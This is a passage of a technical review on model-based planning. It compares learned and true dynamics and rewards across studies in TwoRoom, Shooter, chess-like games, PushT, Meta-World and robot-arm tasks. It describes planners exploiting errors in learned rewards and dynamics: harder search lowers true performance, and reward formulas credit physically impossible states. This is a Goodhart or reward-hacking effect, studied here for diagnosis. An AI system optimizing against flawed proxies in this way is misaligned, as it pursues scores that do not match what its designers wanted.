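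The 98% result came from changing the cost while keeping the same dynamics and search, so neither the dynamics nor the search can have prevented success on most of those tasks before. This holds even though the new cost was itself a learned network, because if any cost lets the planner succeed, the predictions were good enough.

If replacing the cost makes planning succeed, that can show the learned dynamics weren't causing the failures, but if planning still fails, the cause remains unclear. With the original authors' weights, planning with the better of the two new costs still failed on 30% of the tasks. Those failures might come from prediction errors, but they might equally come from remaining faults in the new cost or from the search.

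Tests on nearby goals alone would not have revealed the problem with the cost. For goals 25 steps away, the reproduction's weights already succeeded 94% of the time with the old cost, and the two new costs changed that to 92% and 98%.

### Why the order reversed

The learned step count ranked first with one set of weights and a distant second with the other. Singh attributes the difference to predicted embeddings drifting away from the real ones the step count was trained on. With the reproduction's weights, Singh measured an average step-count error of 12.5 frames on real embeddings and 12.9 on predicted ones. With the original paper's weights, the error rose from 10.4 frames on real embeddings to 18.0 on predicted ones.

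Decoded positions were more reliable because the decoder is linear. A small error in the embedding shifts the decoded position by a proportional amount, whereas a network with several layers can produce a wildly wrong output for an input unlike its training data.

Singh tried to fix the problem by also training the step count on predicted embeddings. With the original authors' weights, the average error on predicted embeddings fell to 8.2 frames, compared with 12.9 frames on the reproduction's weights. But this version reached only 34% of the goals, so drift in the predictor, at least as this average measures it, can't be the whole explanation. A likely reason is that the extra training examples came from recorded actions, while CEM tries many other actions and keeps those that score well. The planner may therefore have found predicted embeddings for which the step count was far too low,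 and such cases could be too rare in the recordings to affect the average.

The evidence is stronger for one of the two reversals in the ranking than for the other. Singh used the same 50 episodes for each comparison. With the reproduction's weights, the step count failed in only one episode and succeeded in five more than the decoded positions did. An exact test gives p = 0.06 if the decoded positions also failed in that one episode and p = 0.13 if they didn't, so the difference could be chance. With the original authors' weights, the decoded positions succeeded in 18 more episodes than the step count did, a difference too large for chance to be a good explanation.

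This matters for Singh's account of why the step count did better. For pairs of positions the same distance apart, the step count gives a 24% higher cost when the wall lies between them. The distance between embeddings is 4% lower in those cases, and the wall does not affect the distance between decoded positions. Singh concludes that a planner needs a measure of how reachable the goal is rather than how near it is. That makes sense in a map with a wall, but a lead of five episodes is weak evidence for it.

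### Neither cost is the true reward

The true reward in TwoRoom is whether the agent reaches the goal, and the ideal planning cost would be the fewest steps still needed to get there. The decoded distance is measured straight through the wall, and the decoded positions are off by about 1.7 units on average. The learned step count comes from recordings in which the agent may have wandered, so two frames can be 60 steps apart even if a direct walk would take 20. Singh's experiment replaced a bad learned cost with better ones, which isn't quite the comparison in the four-cell design. With the original authors' weights, planning with the true remaining distance might score much higher than 70%, or barely higher.

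The evidence also comes from a single simple map, with one training run for each set of weights. Singh examined two more sets and found that success rates on distant goals across the four sets (80%, 66%, 26% and 14%) followed the same order as the correlation between embedding distance and real distance. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sets also differ in how much history the networks see and how they represent actions.

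The published errors don't support Singh's further claim that success ran in the opposite order to prediction accuracy. Of the three sets with a reported prediction error, the least accurate (0.829) did have the highest success rate, at 80%. But the most accurate (0.116) came second at 26%, and the one in between came last at 14%.

### A true reward can misread a wrong prediction

Singh's step count did poorly on predicted states because it was learned from real ones. A reward that isn't learned can have the same problem. Talvitie shows this with a simple video game called Shooter, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires bullets at three targets near the top. Firing costs 1 point. Hitting a target in its middle earns 20 points and hitting it elsewhere earns 10, and the game draws a different explosion for each kind of hit.

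The learned dynamics predict each pixel of the next screen using only a small patch of the current screen around that pixel. In one version, the patch is too small to include the bullet just below the target, so the dynamics can't predict the explosion properly and produce a garbled picture that never appears in the real game.

The true reward function checks for explosions that the game can actually draw, finds none in the garbled picture, and gives it 0 points. Suppose a bullet takes three steps to hit the middle of a target. With Talvitie's discount factor of 0.9, the shot would be worth 20 × 0.9³ − 1, or about 13.6 points, under a correct forecast. With the garbled explosion, the same shot appears to lose 1 point, so the planner has no reason to fire.

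A reward function that gave the garbled picture 20 points would lead to much better play. Talvitie trains one by running the same actions in the learned dynamics and in the real game, then labeling each predicted screen with the reward the real game gave at that step. The reward network learns which rewards tend to go with the mistakes of these particular dynamics, so it might be useless with any others.

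In three versions of the game, Talvitie compared the true reward with one trained on real screens and one trained on predicted screens. For each action, the planner tried 50 random continuations of 20 steps, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

In the first version, the learned dynamics could in principle predict everything. With ordinary training, the planner did about as well with them as with the real game, whichever reward it used. A second training method, which trains the dynamics to recover from their own errors, made them slightly less accurate in this version, and the planner then did slightly worse with the true reward than with the learned ones.

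In the second version, the middle of each target moved from side to side in a way the learned dynamics couldn't predict. Both learned rewards beat the true one, and the reward trained on predicted screens did best. In the third version, which had the garbled explosions, the true reward failed with both methods of training the dynamics. With the second method, the reward trained on predicted screens performed nearly as well as a planner with a perfect model of the game.

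Even the reward trained on real screens beat the true one. It had learned to associate points with small patterns of pixels, and some of those patterns survived in the garbled explosions. Talvitie calls this a coincidence, since the reward was never trained on impossible screens.

These experiments retrain the agents, so they don't isolate the reward as cleanly as a swap in a finished planner would. Each agent gathers part of its training data by following its own current plan. An agent that never fires because it predicts no benefit will collect fewer examples of explosions, which can also make its learned dynamics worse. Still, the garbled explosion is enough to explain why the true reward fails in the third version, and more data couldn't have fixed the predicted explosion because the patch was too small.

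### What counts as true in an impossible state

Talvitie's example raises a problem for testing learned dynamics with the true reward. A reward function is accurate if it gives the right number of points in every state that can occur, so it can assign any score to an impossible state. Two experimenters could therefore both use "the true reward" and get different results, because one wrote a rule that recognizes only exact explosions and the other wrote one that accepts anything similar.

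A reward that works as intended on real states can score predicted states too low or too high. The explosion detector scores them too low, so the planner misses good plans. The reward formulas for the humanoid and for the ball and cup gave high scores to a floating body and to a ball that had passed through solid material, so the planner chose bad plans.

An experimenter can look for this by running the same plans in both the learned dynamics and the simulator and comparing the true rewards at every step. The sign of any difference shows whether the planner will tend to avoid those plans or seek them out. The plans should include some that the planner favours, because the ball went through the cup only in plans the search had found.

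Without such a check, poor performance with the true reward is hard to interpret. In the third version of Shooter, replacing the specially trained reward with the true one would make a planner that works well fail. An engineer who saw only that result might conclude that the true reward was too hard to plan with, when the problem is actually in the learned dynamics and the learned reward had been compensating for it.

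### When the agent trains inside its own model

Some agents use a learned reward to train a policy and never search when they act. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model*, built one for battles in the video game StarCraft, where several units have to cooperate. Their system has separate networks for the dynamics and the reward so that the same dynamics can serve tasks with different rewards. The units first act out battles inside the learned dynamics, the reward network then scores each step, and the policy learns from the scored battles.

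This makes the reward easy to replace, since an experimenter could change the rewards in the imagined battles without changing the battles themselves. But the reward network processes the whole battle before it scores any step, and it gives each unit its own reward. If the game's rule gives the team a single reward, swapping it in would correct the network's mistakes but also remove the information about which unit deserved credit, and the policy might learn more slowly.

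The true reward would also have to be calculated from predicted battles. Liu and colleagues treat a unit as dead once its predicted health drops below zero, and ignore its predicted rewards from then on. If the dynamics wrongly predict that a unit has died, the true reward can't restore the points that unit would have gone on to earn.

A further term in the training objective penalises the policy for straying from the actions that the dynamics network predicts, based on the recorded battles. This steers the policy away from unfamiliar situations where either network might be wrong, but it also limits how much any reward can change the policy's behaviour. If a policy trained with the true reward behaved much like the original, the learned reward might have been accurate, or the penalty might have kept both policies close to the recordings. Repeating the comparison with a weaker penalty would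 help distinguish these explanations, but it would also let the policy reach situations where the dynamics network is less reliable.

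## What happens with the true dynamics and a learned reward?

A planner with the true dynamics predicts the outcome of every plan correctly. If it considers a good plan but still prefers a bad one, it must be scoring outcomes wrongly. Pairing the true dynamics with a learned reward is therefore the most direct test of whether an agent represents its goal wrongly.

Chess programs have used a similar pairing for decades. The rules give them exact dynamics, but they can rarely search to the end of the game, so they stop after some number of moves and estimate who is winning with an evaluation function, which does the same job as a planner's value function. Programmers used to write this function by hand and now usually train it.

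### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Around 1980, the computer scientists Dana Nau, Don Beal and Judea Pearl found artificial games in which deeper search led to worse moves, a result now known as game-tree pathology. The search used minimax, which works backwards from the last positions it examines and assumes each player will choose the move with the best value for that player.

A small tree shows how this can go wrong. Suppose you can play A or B. After A, you win whatever the opponent does. After B, the opponent has one winning reply and one losing reply. The evaluation function labels each position a win or a loss for you, and each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If both moves get the same label, the program picks one at random with equal probability.

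| | Evaluates after your move | Evaluates after the opponent's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudges A as a loss | 10% | 19% |
| Misjudges B as a win | 10% | 9% |
| Chooses A | 90% | 86% |

With the deeper search, the program rates A as a win only if it labels both replies correctly (0.9² = 81%). It wrongly rates B as a win only if it mislabels the reply that beats you and correctly labels the other one (0.1 × 0.9 = 9%). Minimax looks for the opponent's best reply, so a single error in the opponent's favour makes the program rate A as a loss. The search is selecting errors that favour the opponent, which is the selection effect behind exploitation.

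In larger trees the errors can keep growing. Suppose every position has b moves, the outcomes of different moves are independent, and the share of positions that the player to move can win, w, is the same at every level. This requires w = 1 − w^b, which gives w = 0.618 for b = 2. Let a be the chance of misjudging a won position and c the chance of misjudging a lost one. When the errors are small, searching one level deeper changes them to roughly

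c′ = b·a and a′ = q·c

where q is the chance that a won position has only one winning move. Two more levels therefore multiply the errors by about b·q, which is 1.5 with two moves per position, 2.0 with three and 2.6 with five. With two moves and 10% errors, the program picks the winning move over the losing one 90% of the time if it evaluates the two resulting positions directly, 81% if it searches four levels deeper, and 69% if it searches eight levels deeper.

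Most real games don't behave like this. According to *Research Re* (2024), several studies found a strong correlation between deeper search and better play. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) describes how Nau and colleagues reconciled the two findings in 2010. Pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, when nearby positions have unrelated values, and when the evaluation function can give only a few scores. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead will usually still be ahead two moves later, so the independence assumption fails. Even so, Nau and colleagues found pathology in parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

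Another suspected cause is that every win in the artificial games comes at the same depth. Abramson tested this with two evaluation functions in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013, first published in 1985). Deeper search made play worse with the function that detected wins only at the bottom of the tree, but the pathology disappeared with the one that detected them at various levels.

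### Tree search that averages

Monte Carlo tree search averages the results of its simulations, which might make it less sensitive to a single error. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested its most common form on artificial games with an adjustable critical rate, generating 500 games for each setting and running the search for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. In these games, every won position has one move that is guaranteed to keep the win, and the critical rate is the chance that each other move throws it away.

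With a critical rate of 1, more search led to worse decisions at every setting tested. At 0.9, the effect was clearest in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored more evenly, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. In chess, 40–50% of the sampled positions had a critical rate above 0.9, but the rate varies within a game, and the study leaves open whether the pathology occurs in real games.

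Nguyen and Ramanujan also prove that a search that explores evenly enough can get worse even if it evaluates every position perfectly. The reason is that wins become about equally common below the good and bad moves. The difference between the two shares shrinks at each level by the factor

k = 1 − γ(1 − 1/b)

where γ is the critical rate. With two moves per position and γ = 1, the difference halves at every level and is only 0.1 percentage points after ten levels. With γ = 0.5, it is still 5.6 points. A search that averages over many deep positions therefore loses the information that it had when it looked only at the first few. So a program that plays worse with more search, despite knowing the rules exactly, doesn't necessarily have a faulty evaluation function.

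### Perfect predictions, but no good plans

When *IMWM* swapped in the true dynamics, CEM still minimized the distance between embeddings and ran 30 rounds of 300 candidates. The two tasks were Two-Room, the map with a dividing wall and a door, and OGBench-Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube. Each planner attempted 600 episodes per task.

| | Two-Room | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Success with learned dynamics | 87.7% | 66.2% |
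| Success with true dynamics | 85.5% | 76.8% |
| Failed episodes with true dynamics | 87 | 139 |
| Of these, episodes with no goal-reaching candidate at either logged decision | 86 | 127 |

If we treat the episodes as independent, the difference on Two-Room is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance, while the gain on OGBench-Cube is about four standard errors. Perfect predictions removed nearly a third of the failures on OGBench-Cube.

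The last row is the main evidence about the cost. *IMWM* logged the candidates at two planning decisions per episode. In most failures, none of them reached the goal, so even a perfect cost couldn't have chosen one that did. When some candidates did reach the goal, the cost ranked one of them first in 99.6% of decisions on Two-Room and 95.6% on OGBench-Cube. *IMWM* concludes that the bottleneck is the search.

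But the cost also affects which candidates CEM tries after the first round. When any logged candidate reached the goal, 93–95% of the logged candidates did. That suggests the logged candidates came from late in the search, after the cost had narrowed it. A misleading cost could have steered CEM away from good plans in the early rounds, and the log would look the same.

Two other comparisons in *IMWM*, both with the learned predictor, help separate these explanations. The first kept the same cost but started the search from the actions of a similar recorded demonstration. Success rose from 87.7% to 98.2% on Two-Room and from 66.2% to 88.3% on OGBench-Cube, so the cost was good enough when the search had a good starting point.

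In the second, the search kept its usual starting point, but the cost also included a learned score for how well the actions fit the start and the goal. Success rose to 98.8% on Two-Room, where the new score had ten times the weight of the old cost, and to 76.8% on OGBench-Cube. On Two-Room, then, improving either the starting point or the cost was enough to prevent most of the failures. Blaming the search alone would be too simple, especially since Singh also raised success on distant goals in this kind of task by changing only the cost.

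### Why one budget isn't enough

*IMWM* used a single search budget with the true dynamics. A larger budget might raise success by finding plans that reach the goal, or lower it by finding plans that end near the goal picture's embedding without completing the task. The episodes with no goal-reaching candidates don't test whether the cost can distinguish these two kinds of plan.

With the learned predictor, *IMWM* did vary the number of rounds. Each rate below comes from 50 episodes.

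| | 15 rounds | 30 rounds | 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Cube, first set | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| OGBench-Cube, second set | 62% | 64% | 66% |
| Two-Room | 94% | 90% | 90% |

Adding rounds produces no clear trend, but extra rounds mostly refine a region that CEM has already chosen. Drawing 3,000 candidates per round instead of 300 would better test whether the planner missed good plans elsewhere.

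*IMWM* also proves a limit for the worst case, in which the cost gives no hint until a candidate lands within a distance ε of the one right plan. If a plan consists of m numbers between 0 and 1, and the right plan could be anywhere, a planner that tries n candidates and then outputs one more succeeds with a probability of at most

(n + 1)·c_m·ε^m

where c_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. For ten numbers, ε = 0.1 and 9,000 candidates, that is about two in a million, and doubling the budget only doubles it. The real planner does far better because its cost gives hints along the way, which is another reason to count the cost as part of the search.

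### Rewards that people teach

A picture of the goal shows little of what people want an agent to avoid. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method that generates hypothetical situations for a user to label as good, unsafe or neutral. The labels are used to train a reward network, which a planner then uses.

In one test, an agent moves around a square, where it should reach a goal region and avoid a trap. The experimenters gave the planner the dynamics, in which the next position is the current position plus the chosen movement, with some noise. The test therefore pairs known dynamics with a learned reward, although the users were simulated.

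During training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. Reward networks trained only on the states it visited wrongly gave high scores to positions up and to the right, beyond the goal. When the agent later started in the upper right corner, near the trap, planners with these networks never succeeded. ReQueST's network was trained on labels for the positions with the highest predicted reward, among others. These labels corrected the mistake and taught the network about the trap, and its planner completed the task. The planners had the same dynamics, so the failures came from what the reward networks had learned. The planning horizon was 500 steps throughout, so the experiment didn't test how the results change as the search gets harder.

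*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applied ReQueST to a 3D world in which an agent collects apples. People provided 160 hours of recorded play for learning the dynamics and 10 hours of feedback for learning the reward. The planner always compared 128 random trajectories of 100 steps each. The agent ate two of the three apples on average, and its performance levelled off after about 250 pieces of feedback. That could mean the learned reward was good enough, or that errors in the learned dynamics were preventing further improvement. Planning with the true dynamics could distinguish these explanations.

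*Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (2022) ran ReQueST with a true physics simulator, as a baseline for a different method. It also changed the reward network and first trained it on an expert demonstration, so the results don't isolate the simulator's effect.

### Searching harder for what people seemed to want

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, ran the experiment that these studies left out. Their planner uses the true simulator to predict the outcomes of 256 candidate plans, each 20 steps long. The candidates are noisy versions of a plan from a cloned policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour. A reward network scores them after learning from comparisons, in which a person or a program says which of two clips is better. The planner then averages the candidates, with weights proportional to

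exp(score / λ)

and executes the first action of the average. With a high λ, the temperature, all plans count almost equally. With a low one, the planner nearly always follows the top-scored plan. Bakshi and Bose lowered λ from 3 (gentle search) to 0.01 (hard search). This doesn't change the search budget, because the planner still tries 256 plans, but it makes the planner rely more on the scores.

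The table gives average true performance in points. HalfCheetah and Hopper are simulated running and hopping robots, and their tasks use 2,000 comparisons from crowd workers. In the other two tasks, a robot arm opens a drawer or slides a plate.

| Task and source of comparisons | Cloned policy, no search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
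| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 from a program | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 from one person | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 from a program | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Performance fell in every row when the planner relied more on the learned reward. When the reward was learned from one person's comparisons, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs with gentle search and in none with hard search.

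On HalfCheetah, the control with the true reward improved from 884 to 980 as the planner searched harder, so the learned reward explains why performance fell when it was used. On Hopper, the control fell from 575 to 396, a bigger loss than with the learned reward, because the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and the robot toppled over later than that. Without the control, the learned reward would have seemed to explain the drop on Hopper too.

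Harder search isn't always harmful. In a window-opening task, it beat averaging all the plans equally, whatever the number of comparisons. With 2,000 comparisons instead of 500, hard search also no longer hurt performance on the drawer task, where it scored 948 points and gentle search scored 899. It still hurt on the plate task, where it scored 319 and gentle search scored 977.

In a separate test, Bakshi and Bose used a learned score to pick the best of N noisy actions, and varied N. Picking at random earned 755 points with the drawer and 878 with the plate. Using a score trained on 500 comparisons to pick the best of 16 earned only 530 and 375. A score trained on 2,000 comparisons beat random picking at every N.

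### An accurate reward that plans badly

The reward network trained on one person's drawer comparisons had the highest accuracy on unseen comparisons, 97%, but produced the worst planner. The person had been unable to choose in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose used all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they used only the 245 pairs the person had judged, also in true order, it never did. Dropping 55 random pairs instead didn't do comparable damage. The planner's candidates are all variations on one plan, so it needs a reward that can rank plans of nearly equal quality. Pairs of such plans are the hardest for a person to judge, and the accuracy figure excludes them.

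A short formula shows when harder search starts to hurt. If the planner picks one plan at random using the weights above, with J as the plan's true value, Ĵ as its learned score and η = 1/λ, then

d(average J)/dη = Cov(J, Ĵ)

The covariance is over the candidates, using the planner's current weights. Harder search raises the true value as long as, among the plans the planner already favours, those with higher scores have higher true values. Accuracy on recorded clips is weak evidence of whether this holds. The drawer network trained on 500 comparisons was 88% accurate on unseen comparisons, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true values of the planner's candidates. For Hopper, the correlation was 0.08 on the recorded data and 0.66 on the candidates.

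Bakshi and Bose also show that if the errors have a standard deviation of σ across N candidate plans, the top-scored plan's true gain over an average plan can fall short of the predicted gain by up to σ√(N − 1). For normally distributed scores, the predicted gain is m(N) standard deviations of the scores, with m(N) as in the earlier examples. To guarantee a real gain, σ must therefore be less than 25% of the scores' standard deviation with 100 plans, and less than 10% with 1,000. These limits assume the worst case, in which the errors are concentrated on the chosen plan, and independent errors do far less harm.

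A learned reward can also hurt performance beyond the planning horizon. In the drawer task, the planner's choices lowered the true value of its 20-step plans. In the plate task, they raised it, but the robot still did worse over the whole episode. The same planner did well with the true reward and the same horizon, so the learned reward must have led the robot into positions that made the task harder to finish.

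Better-chosen comparisons recovered much of the lost performance. When half of the 500 drawer comparisons came from the planner's own behaviour, performance under hard search rose from 504 to 834, with the same dynamics and search.

### All four combinations

For HalfCheetah and the drawer, Bakshi and Bose also planned with learned dynamics, which fills in all four cells under hard search.

| | Learned reward | True reward |
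|---|---|---|
| **HalfCheetah, learned dynamics** | 255 | 688 |
| **HalfCheetah, true dynamics** | 262 | 980 |
| **Drawer, learned dynamics** | 650 | 1,013 |
| **Drawer, true dynamics** | 504 | 1,090 |

On HalfCheetah, swapping in the true dynamics raises the score by 7 points with the learned reward and by 292 with the true one. An experimenter who tested only with the learned reward would have concluded that the learned dynamics were nearly perfect. In the drawer task, the same swap lowers the score by 146 points with the learned reward and raises it by 77 with the true one. The drop fits the warning from Ngo and colleagues that better dynamics can make an agent pursue the wrong goal more competently, but it could also be chance, since the standard error of the 504 score alone is 74 points.

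The learned reward's effect is much clearer. When the dynamics were learned too, going from gentle to hard search lowered performance from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer task, so the drop occurs with either kind of dynamics. With the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy in both tasks, even when the dynamics were learned.

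## Which component is to blame when more search lowers performance?

Bakshi and Bose repeated the search with the true reward and found that the learned reward was why searching harder lowered performance. In other planners, the cause may be the learned dynamics or a search that misses good plans. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia and colleagues used a method for telling these causes apart and also tested a larger search budget. Their planners use CEM to search for actions whose predicted outcome is close to a goal image.

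For most tasks, the experimenters replay a stretch of 30 recorded commands in the simulator and use the last camera frame as the goal. The recorded commands are therefore a known solution, which the planner is never given.

### Three measurements

Jia and colleagues first run the planner's candidates in the simulator. If none succeeds, a better way of choosing among them would not have solved the task.

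They then compute the planning cost of the known solution, using the learned dynamics to predict its outcome, as the planner would for any candidate. If this cost is lower than every candidate's, they call the case a search failure, because the planner would have ranked the known solution first if the search had tried it. If some candidate's cost is as low or lower, they call it a scoring failure, because the planner would not have ranked the known solution above all the plans it tried.

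A scoring failure could come from the dynamics, which predict the outcomes, or from the cost, which rates them. To separate the two, the experimenters run each plan in the simulator, encode the camera frame it reaches, and apply the same cost to that frame. This swap by rescoring replaces the learned dynamics with the simulator but keeps the cost and the list of plans the same. If the cost ranks plans well on their real outcomes but badly on their predicted ones, the dynamics are at fault. The same measurement would help explain the scene in which Chen found that extra updates lowered the predicted cost but made the task fail.

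### Different causes on PushT and Meta-World

On PushT, a planner using the DINO-WM dynamics failed on 20 of the 64 tasks that Jia and colleagues used for development. In 17 of the failures, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than all 900 recorded candidates, so the search caused these failures. The other three were the only failures in which any recorded candidate succeeded.

An unrecorded candidate might have changed some of these labels, but the results were similar on 96 further tasks, where the experimenters compared the known solution with every candidate. The search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and in 23 of 28 with a second network, JEPA-WM. The choice of known solution doesn't seem to matter much either. The experimenters replaced it with slightly altered versions that still worked, and in each of the 20 development failures, most versions led to the original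 label.

The result was the opposite on Meta-World, where none of the planner's failures was a search failure. On 112 robot-arm tasks, it failed 67 times with DINO-WM and 85 times with JEPA-WM. With DINO-WM, the plans CEM chose had a median predicted cost of 0.32, while the known solutions, whose real cost was zero, had a median predicted cost of 0.58.

To find out why, Jia and colleagues ran four other plans for each task and used AUROC to measure how well the cost separated successes from failures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, so a perfect cost scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. With DINO-WM, the AUROC was 0.94 on real outcomes and 0.54 on predicted ones. The cost function was the same both times, so the learned dynamics caused the drop.

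The learned dynamics can still compare ordinary plans moderately well, but they do much worse on plans that a search has picked out. Three of the four plans were chosen using predicted cost, so they tended to have low predicted costs. On 168 new tasks, the experimenters instead compared 30 recorded action sequences per task. Predicted and real costs then had a median rank correlation of 0.53, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

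### Swapping the dynamics at several budgets

Those 30 sequences also allow a component swap at several budgets. Jia and colleagues had the planner choose from random subsets of different sizes. Because they had already run every sequence in the simulator, they could repeat the choice using the cost of the real outcomes. They also checked whether each subset contained a sequence that succeeded. A planner with the true dynamics and the task's own success rule would always choose a successful sequence if the subset contained one, so the results fill three of the four cells. The table shows success rates with DINO-WM.

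| | 1 sequence | 5 sequences | 30 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics, learned cost | 45% | 54% | 50% |
| True dynamics, learned cost | 45% | 68% | 80% |
| True dynamics, true reward | 45% | 77% | 95% |

With the learned dynamics, success peaks somewhere between 5 and 12 sequences and then drops by about four points, while with the true dynamics and the same cost, it keeps rising. If the drop is real, errors in the dynamics caused it. But the drop amounts to only about seven tasks, and the experimenters did this analysis after they knew the other results, so chance could explain it.

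The evidence that the gap between the first two rows widens is much stronger. Going from one sequence to thirty gained 8 tasks with the learned dynamics (95% interval −6 to 22) and 58 with the true ones (47 to 69). The results with JEPA-WM were nearly the same.

The cost also introduces errors. With 30 sequences and the true dynamics, planning with the cost scores 15 points lower than planning with the success rule. Jia and colleagues didn't test the fourth combination, the learned dynamics with the success rule, so we can't tell how the two kinds of error interact or how much the true reward would help the planner as built.

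### Four times as many candidates

A larger CEM search explores new places as well as choosing from a longer list, so Jia and colleagues raised the number of candidates per round from 300 to 1,200 and compared the lowest-cost plans from the two searches.

They expected the real cost to follow the predicted cost on PushT but not on Meta-World. The PushT tasks whose predicted cost improved most should also tend to improve most in real cost. Before measuring any real costs for the larger search, they predicted a rank correlation between the two changes above 0.2 on PushT and below 0.2 on Meta-World, and all four predictions held.

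| | Correlation between the changes | Median predicted cost | Median real cost | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 0.51 | 0.067 to 0.059 | 0.170 to 0.126 | 62 to 70 of 96 |
| PushT, JEPA-WM | 0.24 | 0.081 to 0.072 | 0.112 to 0.109 | 68 to 70 of 96 |
| Meta-World, DINO-WM | −0.10 | 0.317 to 0.308 | 0.628 to 0.667 | 45 to 43 of 112 |
| Meta-World, JEPA-WM | −0.02 | 0.345 to 0.335 | 0.664 to 0.664 | 27 to 34 of 112 |

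The correlations clearly differ between the two environments with DINO-WM, but they may not differ with JEPA-WM, where the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to 0.61.

The declines were small. Only one of the four success counts fell, by two tasks. The larger search gained 11 tasks and lost 13, a difference well within chance. With JEPA-WM on the same tasks, success rose from 27 to 34. The rise was larger than the experimenters had predicted, but it could also be chance (p = 0.21). In 9 of the 15 newly solved tasks, the hand or the object ended within half a centimetre of the limit for success. On Meta-World, the larger search almost always lowered the predicted cost (on 108 of 112 tasks with either network) but did little to lower the real cost, so most of the extra computation was wasted.

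Smaller searches did slightly worse. On 28 Meta-World development tasks, the planner with DINO-WM solved 9 with either 30 or 60 candidates per round and 13 with 300. With JEPA-WM, it solved 8 with either 30 or 60 and 11 with 300. Every failure in these runs was a scoring failure, even with 30 candidates. More search can apparently help a little when the dynamics are the main problem.

On PushT, the labels didn't predict which failures a larger search would fix. Searching with four times as many samples fixed 16 of the 52 search failures and 3 of the 10 scoring failures, or about 30% of each. Even when the search is at fault, the larger set of samples may not include a good plan.

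Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, found a similar pattern in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. Their planner starts with random actions and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the predicted cost. They ran its plans from 720 saved states and measured the squared distance between embeddings of where each plan ended and its subgoal. This real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments. It was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling.

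Liu and colleagues also had the same dynamics network rank eight plans at a time. The rank correlation between predicted and real errors was 0.41 when the plans were recorded actions and −0.03 when they were the winners of eight separate searches. Among the winners, the network picked the best plan 12.0% of the time, about what guessing would give. The real error exceeded the predicted one by 17.4 on average for the winners, but by only 1.9 for the recorded actions. The winners may have been harder to rank because they were more alike, but that wouldn't explain this difference.

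In AntMaze too, any harm to actual performance was slight. When Liu and colleagues started from plans that a separate network proposed, the robot reached its goal in 84.0% of episodes with no adjustments, 94.7% with two and 90.7% with twenty. With 150 episodes per setting, the drop between two and twenty adjustments is about 1.3 standard errors.

### What an error bound can explain

Jia and colleagues explain these results with the error bound mentioned earlier. Its proof starts by splitting the predicted cost of a plan a into two parts:

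c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

where c_real(a) is the cost of its real outcome and ε(a) is the error that the dynamics introduce. Let â be the plan with the lowest predicted cost and a* the plan with the lowest real cost. The planner prefers â, so

c_real(â) + ε(â) ≤ c_real(a*) + ε(a*)

and therefore

c_real(â) − c_real(a*) ≤ ε(a*) − ε(â)

The planner can't lose more than the difference between two errors. Suppose the errors average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The largest of N such errors is then at most σ√(2 log N) on average, and the smallest is at least −σ√(2 log N). The average loss is therefore at most

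2σ√(2 log N)

When σ is small compared with the real differences between plans, the planner chooses well among the plans it has tried, so its failures must come from not trying good ones. When σ is large, the winning plan may have a low predicted cost mostly because of an error, which is the optimizer's curse again.

The proof also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the real costs and that the list of candidates doesn't depend on the errors. CEM breaks the second assumption after its first round because it samples new candidates around the best-scored plans. This can fill later rounds with overrated plans, so the errors in those rounds no longer average zero.

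The Meta-World measurements with DINO-WM fit this account. For the known solutions, the median real cost was 0.58 lower than predicted. It was 0.14 lower than predicted when the planner chose from 100 recorded sequences, but 0.29 higher for the best-scored plan from CEM's final round. The learned dynamics made recorded actions look worse than they were and the actions CEM found look better than they were.

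For these reasons, Jia and colleagues use the bound to suggest predictions for CEM but don't claim that it applies directly. Even if it did apply, it wouldn't predict a collapse. Quadrupling the candidates from 9,000 to 36,000 raises the limit only from 8.5σ to 9.2σ, and as the earlier examples showed, independent normal errors slow a planner's improvement without reversing it.

### Making only the dynamics worse

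PushT and Meta-World differ in many ways besides the accuracy of the dynamics. To change only the dynamics, Jia and colleagues stayed with PushT and stored the predictor's weights at lower numerical precision. At 4 bits, for example, the weights feeding each unit of the network can take at most 16 values. The encoder, the goal embedding, the planning cost and CEM stayed the same. The table shows the results on 96 new tasks.

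| Precision of the predictor | DINO-WM: solved | Search failures | Scoring failures | JEPA-WM: solved | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 55 | 29 | 12 | 57 | 35 | 4 |
| 6 bits | 34 | 25 | 37 | 59 | 32 | 5 |
| 5 bits | 24 | 19 | 53 | 52 | 35 | 9 |
| 4 bits | 8 | 6 | 82 | 33 | 22 | 41 |

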